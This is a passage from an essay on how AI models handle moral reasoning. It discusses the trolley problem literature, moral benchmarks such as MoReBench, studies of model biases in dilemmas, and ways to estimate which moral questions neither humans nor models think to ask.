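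Fricker calls this an injustice because the gap in the vocabulary came from women's small part in law, politics, journalism and scholarship, the fields that did most to shape public language. The professor also lacked the concept, but only Wood suffered for it. Some of Fricker's critics think Wood and her colleagues understood what was happening and lacked only a term that the benefits office would accept. If so, people who need a concept can use it in conversation for years before it appears in print, and a model that learns mainly from printed and online text would get it late.

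This kind of gap is hard to represent in a table of theories and credences. One can reserve 20% for a theory one hasn't thought of, but the table must also describe each act, and the missing concept would change those descriptions.

### Is the menu more flexible than it looks?

Defenders of the standard list of moral theories can reply that it covers more than it seems to. Philosophers have found ways to restate many theories in consequentialist form, which they call consequentializing. Take a strict rule against lying. The consequentialist version treats your telling a lie as part of the outcome, and ranks any outcome in which you lie below any in which you don't. If you always choose the best outcome on that ranking, you will never lie when you could avoid it. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, have defended the claim that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist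 counterpart that permits exactly the same acts. If they are right, no plausible new theory is entirely missing from the list, because some version of consequentialism already permits the same acts.

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that not every moral view can be recast as consequentialist unless the word loses its meaning. If the ranking of outcomes has to be the same for everyone, it can't express a rule that you must not lie even to prevent two other people from lying. It also can't express the view that sometimes every available act is wrong, since some outcome will always be at least as good as the rest.

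A greater difficulty for this reply is that one can restate only a theory one already has. The simplest recipe shows why. For any theory $T$, give each act $a$ a value:

$$v(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \text{ permits } a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $T$ permits at least one act, the acts that maximize $v$ are exactly those $T$ permits. But you have to know what $T$ permits before you can fill in the values. Dreier and Portmore use more illuminating rankings, but they too start from the verdicts of a familiar theory. Nobody could have used the method in 1974 to discover what was wrong with the professor's behaviour.

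Flexibility also has a drawback in the marsh example. If the first theory is a specific version of consequentialism, it can favour X by 2, but the true theory may be missing from the list. If "consequentialism" is stretched to cover many versions, the list probably includes the true theory, but the first theory no longer favours X by 2 or any other amount, because different versions recommend different things. A reader told that a model is "50% confident in consequentialism" needs to know which sense is meant.

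### Benchmarks that come with a menu

Researchers have built menus like these into the tests that measure how well models reason about ethics. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for scoring the reasoning of models that discuss them. Its 53 expert writers mostly had doctorates, and 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A companion set of 150 dilemmas tells a model which of five theories to reason from:

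- Kantian deontology, on which you must act only on principles that you could consistently want everyone to act on
- Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, on which you should always do whatever brings the most well-being overall
- Aristotelian virtue ethics
- T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if no principle that permits it could be justified to everyone affected
- David Gauthier's contractarianism, on which morality consists of the rules that self-interested bargainers would agree to

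A model can't earn points in this set for reasoning well from Ross's list of duties, from Confucian ethics or from a theory of its own. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a theory a user has chosen, but the result doesn't measure how well a model handles moral theory in general. Models did best on the two most familiar theories, averaging 65.9 for Kantian deontology and 64.8 for utilitarianism, compared with 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. *MoReBench* suggests that the academic literature may contain more of the first two. If models reason worse from theories they have read less about, they will probably do worse still with one that nobody has written down.

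The main set has no list of theories, and its instructions ask for criteria that are as "theory-neutral" as possible. They also tell experts to include only what most good responses would share, and tell reviewers to delete criteria that a substantial portion of moral philosophers would dispute. These are sensible precautions against scoring models by one expert's preferred theory, but they mean that a response can earn credit only for considerations that experts already recognize. Under these rules, a response that identified sexual harassment in 1974 would have earned no credit for doing so.

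Every dilemma in the set also ends, like the trolley dilemma, with a choice between two acts. In one, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows signs of altitude sickness, and the team must either push on to collect valuable medical data or turn back. A third course is to split the party, with some climbers taking the sick one down while the others go on. The scoring rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. One gives 3 points for a clear conclusion about whether the party should push on or turn back, and a response that recommends splitting the party might not earn them. Another deducts 3 points for claiming that either option is universally correct, and a grader might apply it to someone who, like Anscombe, thinks certain acts are wrong whatever is at stake.

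These penalties are small, and such a response could still score well on the rest of the rubric. To check that the rubrics were fair, *MoReBench* had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sides scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't favour either of the options on offer, but it doesn't test how they score an option that wasn't offered.

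*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's outlook with a fixed list of 14 pairs of opposing views, such as natural law against legal positivism, which is roughly whether law depends on morality or only on what people have enacted. For each US Supreme Court opinion, a human or a model says which view in each pair it leans towards, or answers "Unknown/Hard to Say". Models agreed with the human annotators nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another (69% of the time). But because every annotator gets the same 14 pairs, they could agree about where a judge stands on each one even if the judge mostly cared about something else. An annotator who suspects this can only answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and Zheng and colleagues leave those answers out when they average a judge's past opinions into a profile.

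They tested whether their list of 14 pairs captures anything real by giving ten models a judge's profile, without the judge's name, and asking how the judge would decide a new case. Guessing without the profile was bound to score 50%. With the profile, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best scored 71.2%. So the 14 pairs capture part of what influences judges' decisions. The remaining errors may come from missing dimensions, mistakes in the profiles or the models' weakness at prediction. Moral philosophers can't test the five theories in *MoReBench* this way, because no court will rule on questions such as whether the expedition should have turned back.

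## What does the trolley dilemma leave out?

The trolley dilemma leaves out most of the work that comes before a moral choice, such as finding out what the options are, how likely each is to succeed and how the trouble began. The dilemma supplies the answers as facts. Two models can then disagree about which act is right, but their disagreement won't show whether the dilemma omits something that matters.

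### From the tram to the footbridge

The trolley dilemma began as a passing example in an argument about abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two people who can each save five lives by causing one death. A judge faces a mob that will kill five hostages unless he punishes somebody for a crime. The culprit is unknown, so he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver of a runaway tram is heading towards five men working on the track. His only alternative is to steer onto another track, where he will kill one man. Foot expects us to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but to be appalled at the idea of framing an innocent man. She asks what explains the difference.

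Catholic thinkers explained the difference by the doctrine of double effect, which says that we may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that we may not aim at. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped. Foot preferred another explanation, that we have a stricter duty to avoid injuring people than to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can, but the judge would be injuring one man to help five others.

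The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this explanation by changing the case. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) has the driver faint and puts a bystander next to a switch. The driver would have killed the five if he had stayed awake and done nothing, but the bystander only lets them die if he does nothing. By Foot's reasoning, the bystander should leave the switch alone because he would be injuring one man to help five, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it.

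In Thomson's footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a bridge into its path. Everyone she asked said this would be wrong, although again one person would die and five would live. Perhaps the difference is that pushing the fat man uses him to stop the trolley, while the bystander doesn't need the man on the side track. Thomson tested this with a case in which the side track loops back to the five. Now only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them, so the bystander does need him. She thought the extra bit of track couldn't make much moral difference.

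| Case | If the agent does nothing | Does the agent need the one man? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | kills five | no | may turn the trolley |
| Bystander | lets five die | no | may turn the trolley |
| Loop | lets five die | yes | may turn the trolley |
| Footbridge | lets five die | yes | may not push |

She proposed that the bystander may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, as long as the means he uses don't themselves violate anyone's rights. Throwing a switch doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights, but shoving a man off a bridge would violate his even if he survived.

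If two models agree about the driver but disagree about the bystander, they probably differ over whether killing is worse than letting die. In the forum test of 2026, though, all the models turned the trolley and none pushed the man.

### What the author settles in advance

The comparisons work because so little changes from one case to the next. Foot and Thomson settle at least five things before anyone has to judge.

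- There are two options. Thomson puts the track in a valley with steep sides, so that the five can't get off it. Foot mentions an older story about explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. The obvious course is to wait until he gets thinner, she says, "but philosophers have arranged that floodwaters should be rising".
- The outcomes are certain. Foot admits that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on.
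- The people are strangers. Thomson notes that the answer might change if the five were Mafia members who had tied the one man to the track.
- The agent chooses once, in a moment. He can't try something, see what happens and think again.
- Nobody asks how the situation arose, for instance why the brakes failed or why men were working on a track in use.

Thomson did vary the last of these. In another of her cases, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs, which everyone she asked thought was wrong. She then supposed that the surgeon had made the five ill, either by carelessly giving them the wrong drug or by poisoning them for an inheritance, and still thought he must not operate. But Thomson herself raised the question of why the five were ill, and a reader can answer the original case without considering it.

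### Risks to people nobody can name

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks these simplifications have distorted moral philosophy. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues that almost all the harm people do outside crime comes from useful activities that carry some risk to others nobody can yet identify. Her examples, reported in Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, are getting in a car, reroofing a house and walking onto a crowded bus. Trolley cases have an individual agent, a known victim and a single decision, and she doubts that principles drawn from them can apply to anything else.

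Take a principle that one may not kill an innocent person to benefit others. If it also forbids any chance of killing someone, nobody may drive. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), makes this charge against philosophers who refuse to add up benefits and harms across people: their principles would rule out all action if they covered ordinary conduct. Suppose instead that the principle allows very small risks. Let each car trip have a one in 50 million chance of killing a bystander, and let the drivers of a city make 100 million trips a year. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one death is

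$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86.$$

No driver breaks the principle, but a city that permits all the trips can expect two deaths a year. Whether the city may permit all the trips is a question about policy, and the template doesn't cover policies.

Fried's conclusion may be too strong. In the 2023 collection *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer summarizes a reply by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless. They treat exposing someone to a risk as a kind of harm, and hold that people have a right against it that other considerations can outweigh. They then restate the doctrine of double effect in terms of probabilities. If this works, principles from trolley cases can cover risky conduct, though a critic's complaint about what the cases left out prompted the extension.

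The Kant scholar Allen Wood objected to the certainty of the outcomes on different grounds. He says that a real bystander would be breaking the law by touching the switch, and couldn't know whether a dozen more people stood farther down the side track, just out of sight. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, quotes this objection from an earlier book of Wood's and notes that Wood repeats it in his commentary in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*.

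As for the second worry, if the chance that a dozen more people are hidden on the side track is $p$, turning the trolley kills $1 + 12p$ people on average. That exceeds five only when $p$ is above one third, and there might be hidden people on the main track too. So this uncertainty wouldn't usually change the verdict of someone who simply counts lives.

Wood's larger point holds despite the arithmetic. When people agree that the bystander should throw the switch, we can't tell which moral beliefs led them to that answer, because some may be judging the case as written and others the case as it would be in real life. Sedacca's *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem* quotes two researchers, Kortenkamp and Moore, on a 1992 finding that people making non-moral decisions pay less attention to consequences when outcomes are uncertain. If moral decisions are similar, cases with guaranteed outcomes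 make people look more concerned with consequences than they are. The models' agreement about the switch is even harder to interpret. It might reflect a belief that the number of lives saved matters, or only that "turn it" is the most common answer in the thousands of pages about trolleys they learned from.

Wood concedes that he expects there will always be situations that force stark trade-offs between people's deepest interests, because people are vulnerable and sometimes wicked.

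### Amy and the stolen drug

Some critics object to the focus on dilemmas itself, not only to the details of the template. In a 1971 article called "Quandary Ethics", the philosopher Edmund Pincoffs asked why moral philosophers had come to see their subject as solving quandaries. Aristotle and others had been more interested in what makes a good character and how people acquire one. Pincoffs also thought that what someone should do in a quandary can depend on who they are and what they have committed themselves to. In Thomson's case, the person at the switch could be anyone.

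Guy Crain's *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023) adds that readers imagine the details of the nameless agent and end up with a standard figure unlike many real people. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, reply that it doesn't matter if everyone pictures the surgeon as George Clooney, so long as they judge that he must not cut up the healthy man. They jokingly invent a surgeon called Sara, with a divorce, student debts and a difficult relationship with her parents, and ask whether she should murder a bystander for his organs. Her life is plainly irrelevant because murder is wrong whoever commits it. But whether the student should lie to her dying relative may well depend on what they have promised each other and how they usually talk, so Pincoffs seems to have the stronger argument in her case.

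The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used dilemmas to measure moral development. In the best known, a woman is dying, and her husband, Heinz, can't afford the drug that might save her. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it from the druggist. Carol Gilligan compared two eleven-year-olds' answers in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, and he saw the dilemma as something like a maths problem with people in it. Amy said that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that perhaps he could borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she said, he might go to jail, and his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more of it. She thought Heinz and the druggist should talk until they found another way.

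The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy came out a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan's explanation was that Amy had been answering a different question. Jake was deciding whether Heinz should steal the drug. Amy took it for granted that he should do something and was trying to work out what. (Gilligan thought the contrast reflected a difference in how boys and girls tend to reason, which later research has not supported well, but her point about the scoring doesn't depend on it.)

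Jake and Amy's disagreement draws attention to the framing because Amy denies that Heinz must either steal or let his wife die. If the interviewer had instead talked to Jake and a boy who thought that Heinz must obey the law, the two boys would have disagreed at least as sharply, but both would have accepted that Heinz had only those two options.

Some of Amy's suggestions break the rules of the test case, because in Kohlberg's full story Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and raised only half of it, and the druggist has refused to let him pay later. But a friend who says "I've tried everything" is reporting what she believes, and it is often worth asking what she has tried. People who bring their troubles to a chatbot are much more like this friend than like Kohlberg. If the student writes that she must either lie to her relative or tell her everything, a model could ask whether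 anyone has found out how much the relative wants to know.

### What a controlled case is good for

Defenders of trolley cases agree that the cases look nothing like ordinary decisions, and say they aren't supposed to. Stoner and Swartwood compare a fanciful case to a randomized trial. A drug trial doesn't need to resemble a doctor's conversation with a patient, because its purpose is to find out whether the drug works, which the doctor then takes into account. In the same way, a fanciful case tests one moral belief, which people can then use or drop in ordinary life.

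In Peter Unger's story, Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it just beyond a railway siding. A train is heading for a trapped child. Bob could save the child by diverting the train onto the siding, where it would wreck the car, but he lets the child die. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous, which challenges the belief that morality can't require large sacrifices for strangers. Someone who gives up that belief will budget differently each month, even if they never face a choice like Bob's.

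The comparison with drug trials is a good one, but it also shows a limit of the method. A flawless trial of a drug against a placebo doesn't show whether an operation would have worked better. Stoner and Swartwood themselves warn against treating a case as a model of a real choice. Some people have used a story in which only torture can reveal where a bomb is to argue that governments should be able to torture, and Stoner and Swartwood call this a gross abuse of the example.

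A refusal to choose can also be an evasion. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, says philosophers build these cases so that one theory permits what another forbids, and that looking for further options wouldn't help anyone decide between the theories. Some real emergencies also resemble trolley cases. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* describes a bus swerving into the lane of a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge, where somebody has to decide beforehand what the car will do. But *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* denies that trolley cases tell us how to program such a car. On that view, the main lesson is to distrust our reactions to particular crashes and rely on more general judgements.

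The blogger Carrier argues that doing nothing is an act we are responsible for. He cites the failure to repair Louisiana's flood defences before Hurricane Katrina, a failure that led to more deaths and expense than the repairs would have. He calls this a trolley problem that people failed. The case also shows what the trolley dilemma leaves out, because the officials had years to act and more than two options.

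Adding an option helped change Thomson's mind about the bystander, though Kamm may be right that a search for other options doesn't settle which theory is true. As Kamm recounts, Thomson imagined in 2008 that the bystander could turn the trolley right, killing one workman, or left, killing himself. If he does nothing, it kills the five. Thomson reasoned that someone who wants to do a good deed and could bear the burden himself may not impose it on another person. The bystander has no duty to die for the five, so if he won't turn the trolley on himself, he must let them die. She concluded that he may not turn it on the workman in the original case either, where sacrificing himself isn't possible.

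Kamm disagrees, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that the new view is mistaken. Whoever is right, Thomson accepted a verdict on the two-option case for more than twenty years, then gave it up after considering a third option. In the forum test, no model took her final position in any run.

### What models do at the switch

The first large studies of how AI models answer trolley problems used the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto published a study that gave written versions of these scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some respects. The models also tended to choose the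 favoured side more consistently than people did. All four models are now obsolete, so their preferences matter less than the design of the test.

This kind of analysis estimates how much each characteristic counts. For social status, for example, the measure is

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{high status}) - \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{low status}).$$

If one model has $\Delta = 0.4$ and another has $\Delta = 0.1$, they disagree about how much status matters, and the test will detect it. But a model that thinks it would be wrong for a car to consider status at all gets $\Delta = 0$, and so does one that accepts the question and chooses at random. If a model refuses to choose, its reply can't enter the calculation. A German government commission on automated driving objected to similar comparisons in 2017, rejecting any choice between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition.

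In a 2025 *PNAS* article, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 more realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a better outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually advised doing nothing, and they did so more often than the people did.

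A second experiment, with 474 people, varied the wording. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the question reversed their advice. People showed no such tendency. A third experiment, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes the biases.

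Suppose the student asks two such models whether she should tell her relative the truth. Both say no, and she takes the second answer as further support for keeping quiet. If she had asked whether she should keep quiet, both might have said no to that too. The models agree with each other on each question, so the error shows up only when a model's two answers are compared. She might see a disagreement if she happened to consult one of the few unbiased models. But every company fine-tunes its chatbots, so choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee finding one without the bias.

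Takemoto and Cheung's team mainly compared verdicts. In a 2025 paper, Keenan Samway and colleagues studied models' reasons, using more than 600 trolley problems. They classified the models' reasoning before answering and their explanations afterwards as consequentialist or deontological. The reasoning leaned towards duties and rules, while the explanations shifted noticeably towards outcomes.

This test can detect a disagreement that a comparison of verdicts would miss, when two models both throw the switch for different reasons. It also suggests, as the experiments on small models in debate did, that a user who compares two models' explanations may not be comparing the considerations that led to the answers. If a reason belongs to neither theory, the test has to leave it out or force it into one of them. The labels are doubtful even for people. Conway and Kahane discuss what dilemmas can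 show in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, and Conway, who defends their use in psychology, says they don't show whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians.

### Noticing the problem

In all these experiments, somebody has already found the moral problem and written it down. In 2025, Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can find it for themselves. They scored six leading models, professional philosophers and people with no special training on several abilities, including picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them appropriately and recognizing when important information was missing. On standard short cases, the models generally did better than the untrained people. In a second experiment, which mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than the human participants.

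That reversal is a reason to distrust good scores on cases like Thomson's, where nearly every detail matters because she chose it for a purpose. Differences between models could also be more useful to a reader when the relevant facts are buried among irrelevant ones. If one model mentions that the relative has twice asked for her test results and the other doesn't, the reader can easily spot the omission, even if both give the same advice. If both overlook her requests, comparing their answers won't reveal that. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may notice more.

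Models also seem to disagree more when the cases are messier. In another 2025 study, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Each model was fairly consistent, but the models often disagreed with each other. Their unanimity at the trolley switch is therefore probably a poor guide to how much disagreement users will see over ordinary quarrels. Even so, each story came from one party to the quarrel, who chose what to mention, and the models had to assign blame. Two models can disagree about who is to blame while neither answer addresses whether blame is what the people involved need to settle.

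None of these experiments counts how often a model does what Amy did and proposes a course that the question didn't mention. One could measure it by writing each dilemma in two versions. Both would name the same two options, but one would leave a good third course possible and the other would rule it out explicitly. The measure would be

$$\Pr(\text{third course proposed} \mid \text{possible}) - \Pr(\text{third course proposed} \mid \text{ruled out}).$$

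A model that always picks one of the two options would score zero, and so would one that tells everybody to talk to a counsellor whatever the story says. To score well, a model would have to look for other options and also accept that sometimes there aren't any. The researchers would have to decide which replies count as a good third option, though, and they could overlook some themselves.

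## How do questions that nobody asks stay hidden?

Questions that nobody asks stay hidden because they produce no answers to disagree about. A reader can sometimes detect a badly posed question from its answers. If two models disagree about the age of the king of France, a reader who knows that France has no king can see the mistake in both replies. But if neither model raises a question, nothing in the transcript shows that it is missing.

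Suppose the student asks two models whether to tell her dying relative the truth, and their answers disagree about honesty and kindness. Neither answer considers whether the relative might want to do something while there is time, such as make peace with an estranged brother. The answers also leave out irrelevant questions, such as what the relative had for breakfast, so the student will probably assume that the question about the brother is irrelevant too. If she consults a third model and its answer doesn't mention the brother either, she will become more confident that he doesn't matter to her decision.

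### Why a question goes unasked

Often nobody has thought of the question, although anyone could have. Asking about the brother, for example, takes no special knowledge or vocabulary. Competition can help here, because each additional model might think of the question, unless they all overlook the same things.

Other questions stay hidden because nobody can formulate them yet. In the 1960s the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger described what he called a b-predicament, in which a question has a right answer that a person can't conceive or state. Questions can be out of reach in the same way. Nobody in 1600 could ask how long radium takes to lose half its radioactivity, and the office that handled Carmita Wood's claim couldn't ask whether she had suffered sexual harassment. Adding models won't help much if they all learned from writing that lacks the concept a question needs.

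People can also keep a question off the agenda when they are able to ask it. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who judged who held power in a city by seeing who got their way in disputed decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by preventing an issue from coming up for decision. In one of their examples, a professor alone in his office resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing when the time comes. He may fear that he will seem disloyal, or expect no one to agree with him. Anyone who studied only the meeting's disputes would conclude that the faculty was happy with the policy.

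People who trust competition to expose errors make a similar mistake, because they look only at what the models dispute. A developer can train its model to avoid a subject, and a user may notice only if she asks about it, as when a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Competition gives some protection if developers avoid different subjects, but less where they share an interest. All of them want people to use their products, for instance, so none has much commercial reason to train its model to ask a user whether she relies on it too much.

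### The broken compass

Some unasked questions would change a great deal if somebody asked them, though many would change nothing. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about how to direct our efforts if we took it into account. He imagines a hiker who is navigating a forest by compass and working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. Two models could disagree about the water and correct each other's arithmetic, and the hiker would still not know which way to go.

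Crucial considerations can also reverse one another. Bostrom calls a series that does this a deliberation ladder, and gives the example of whether to vote in a national election:

1. Vote, to put the better candidate in office.
2. Don't bother, because one vote almost never decides an election.
3. Vote, because the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station.
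4. Don't bother, because in a close election about half the voters choose the worse candidate. Either the candidates are about equally good, or voters' judgement of them is worth very little.

Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the ladder ends there. If one model stops at step 3 and another at step 4, they will disagree, and the reader will learn about the step that one missed. If both stop at step 4, they will agree, and their replies won't show whether there is a step 5. Models that stop at steps 2 and 4 also agree, so a reader who compares only their advice won't notice that one reached a later step.

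He expects such ladders mainly when people try to do as much good as possible for everyone, far into the future. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life, and experience has taught them the basics. By that reasoning, a crucial consideration is less likely to be hidden in the student's question about her relative than in a question about how much insect welfare matters, which could affect many policies because there are so many insects.

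Bostrom admits that he has no crisp answer to what people should do about undiscovered considerations. He suggests avoiding hasty acts, especially irreversible ones, and doing more research to find what is missing. He also suggests changing plans less than a new argument seems to require, because finding one such argument after another is a reason to expect more.

### The odds of a serious unnoticed wrong

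Besides his argument from the record of past societies, Williams has a second reason to suspect that ours is committing serious wrongs unawares, and this one doesn't depend on history. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many members of society. There are many ways for a society to commit one. It can be wrong about who has moral standing, about what harms them, about what is fair, or about how much it owes to people abroad. Someone may be confident of having avoided each mistake and still have little reason to think she has avoided all of them. If she is 95% sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that America's high rate of imprisonment is not a moral catastrophe, the chance that all of them are true is

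$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46.$$

The 46% depends on how the possible mistakes are related. The chance of having avoided all 15 would be 25% if no two could occur together, and 95% if they always occurred together. Williams thinks 46% is too high, partly because some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. But mistakes can also share a cause. A society that cares too little about strangers may be wrong about poverty, prisons and war. He also assumes that there are objective moral truths, so the anti-realist model could reject his argument.

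The argument gives less support to the idea of wrongs that nobody has raised, because people already debate the claims he mentions, about abortion, prisons and world poverty. Beyond these, he says only that there is a non-negligible chance of a catastrophic error about "some issue that nobody has even raised yet". As an illustration, he imagines that each human brain contains a second consciousness that takes orders from the first, so that the United States holds 300 million slaves. Even this idea isn't entirely new, since he cites a 1971 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel on two minds in one body.

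Aristotle, who defended slavery, reports that some people thought it contrary to nature, and slaves almost certainly wondered whether it was just. So some people did question slavery, but those who made the decisions didn't take the question up. If the same is true of today's unnoticed wrongs, somebody has probably written about them, and a model trained on a wide range of text may have learned the question. But it won't necessarily raise the question when a user asks about something else.

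People can't take precautions against a particular wrong that nobody has identified. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to change once it discovers its mistake. His example of what to avoid is a constitutional amendment that the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment on the subject.

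### Estimating how many questions are missing

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, called capture–recapture. Suppose they net 40 fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. Later they net 50 fish and find marks on 25. Since half of the second catch has marks, the 40 marked fish are probably about half of all the fish in the lake, which makes 80. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, with $m$ in both, the estimate is

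$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{25} = 80.$$

The same arithmetic works for questions. Ask one model to list the questions that bear on a decision, then ask another. If they list 40 and 50, with 25 in common, the estimated total is 80. Together they have listed 65, so about 15 are missing. In general, the estimated number missing is

$$\hat{N} - (n_1 + n_2 - m) = \frac{(n_1 - m)(n_2 - m)}{m}.$$

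If the overlap is 40 instead, the longer list contains every question on the shorter one. The estimated total falls to 50, and the formula gives zero missing questions.

The estimate assumes that a fish caught the first time is no more likely than any other to be caught the second time. Models trained on much the same text break this assumption, because questions prominent in that text tend to appear on both lists. The overlap rises and the gap seems to shrink, although nobody has found any more questions. Similarly, if the biologists put both nets in the same corner of the lake, they would estimate only the number of fish in that corner.

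The error can be large even if neither model has copied the other. Suppose 230 questions bear on a decision. Thirty are prominent, and each model has a 0.8 probability of listing any one of them. The other 200 are obscure, and for these the probability is 0.1. On average, each list will contain 44 questions, and about 21 will appear on both.

| | Estimated from the lists | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total questions | 91 | 230 |
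| Listed by at least one model | 67 | 67 |
| Missing | 24 | 163 |

Models find common ideas much more easily than rare ones. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, pooled essays on public debates from five models that were told to vary their arguments. The essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but 67.8% of those that only one had made.

Someone also has to decide which questions on the two lists are the same, and researchers often leave this to software that scores how similar two texts are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that for 8 of 15 prompts, answers with different ideas typically scored above 0.7, the threshold an earlier study had used. If the software counts different questions as the same, it inflates the overlap and makes the gap look smaller still. A low overlap is therefore better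 evidence that questions are missing than a high overlap is that none are.

### How a group loses a question that one member has

In the example with 40 and 50 questions, 15 appear only on the first model's list and 25 only on the second's. A second model is most useful for these questions, but they may disappear if the models discuss what to pursue. The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) studied this problem with facts instead of questions in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Their groups chose among candidates in a simulated political caucus after each member had read only part of the information about the candidates. Psychologists call this kind of arrangement a hidden profile (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong).

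| | X knows | Y knows | Z knows | The group knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of candidate A | first and second | first and third | first and fourth | all four |
| Strengths of candidate B | all three | all three | all three | all three |

The group as a whole knew four good things about candidate A and three about candidate B, but each member knew only two about A, so each began by preferring B. When every member had all the information, groups chose A 83% of the time. Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that when each member had only part of the information, groups rarely chose the better candidate, although together they had everything they needed.

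One reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each member mentions each point she knows with a probability of 0.3. The chance that the group hears a point that all three know is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 0.66,$$

but the chance that it hears a point only one member knows is still 0.3. With five members, the first figure rises to 0.83 and the second doesn't change. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, as *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains. In the table, that means mentioning B's strengths.

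*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks for groups of models. A single model can solve each task if it has all the facts, so a group's failure comes from how its members pool what they know. *Consilience* (2026) reviews 65 such tasks and reports that groups of models fail in many of the same ways humans do.

Some research on groups suggests that consulting rival models could help. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people are more likely to share what only one of them knows if their group disagrees, or if they try to recall the relevant facts before meeting. A user can apply the second finding by having each model list its questions before it sees the other's. But the experimenters in these studies made sure that somebody had each missing fact. Two models trained on the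 same books may each have few questions that the other lacks, and discussion can't reveal a question that neither has.

### Do AI systems propose the same research questions?

Science is a good place to look for missing questions, because researchers publish the ones they pursue. *Argument Collapse* cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic as evidence that research ideas converge across different models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked nine AI agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. In five days they reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would with correct supervision. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing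 methods.

Wen and colleagues had a model sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of method, and measured their variety at each step by

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

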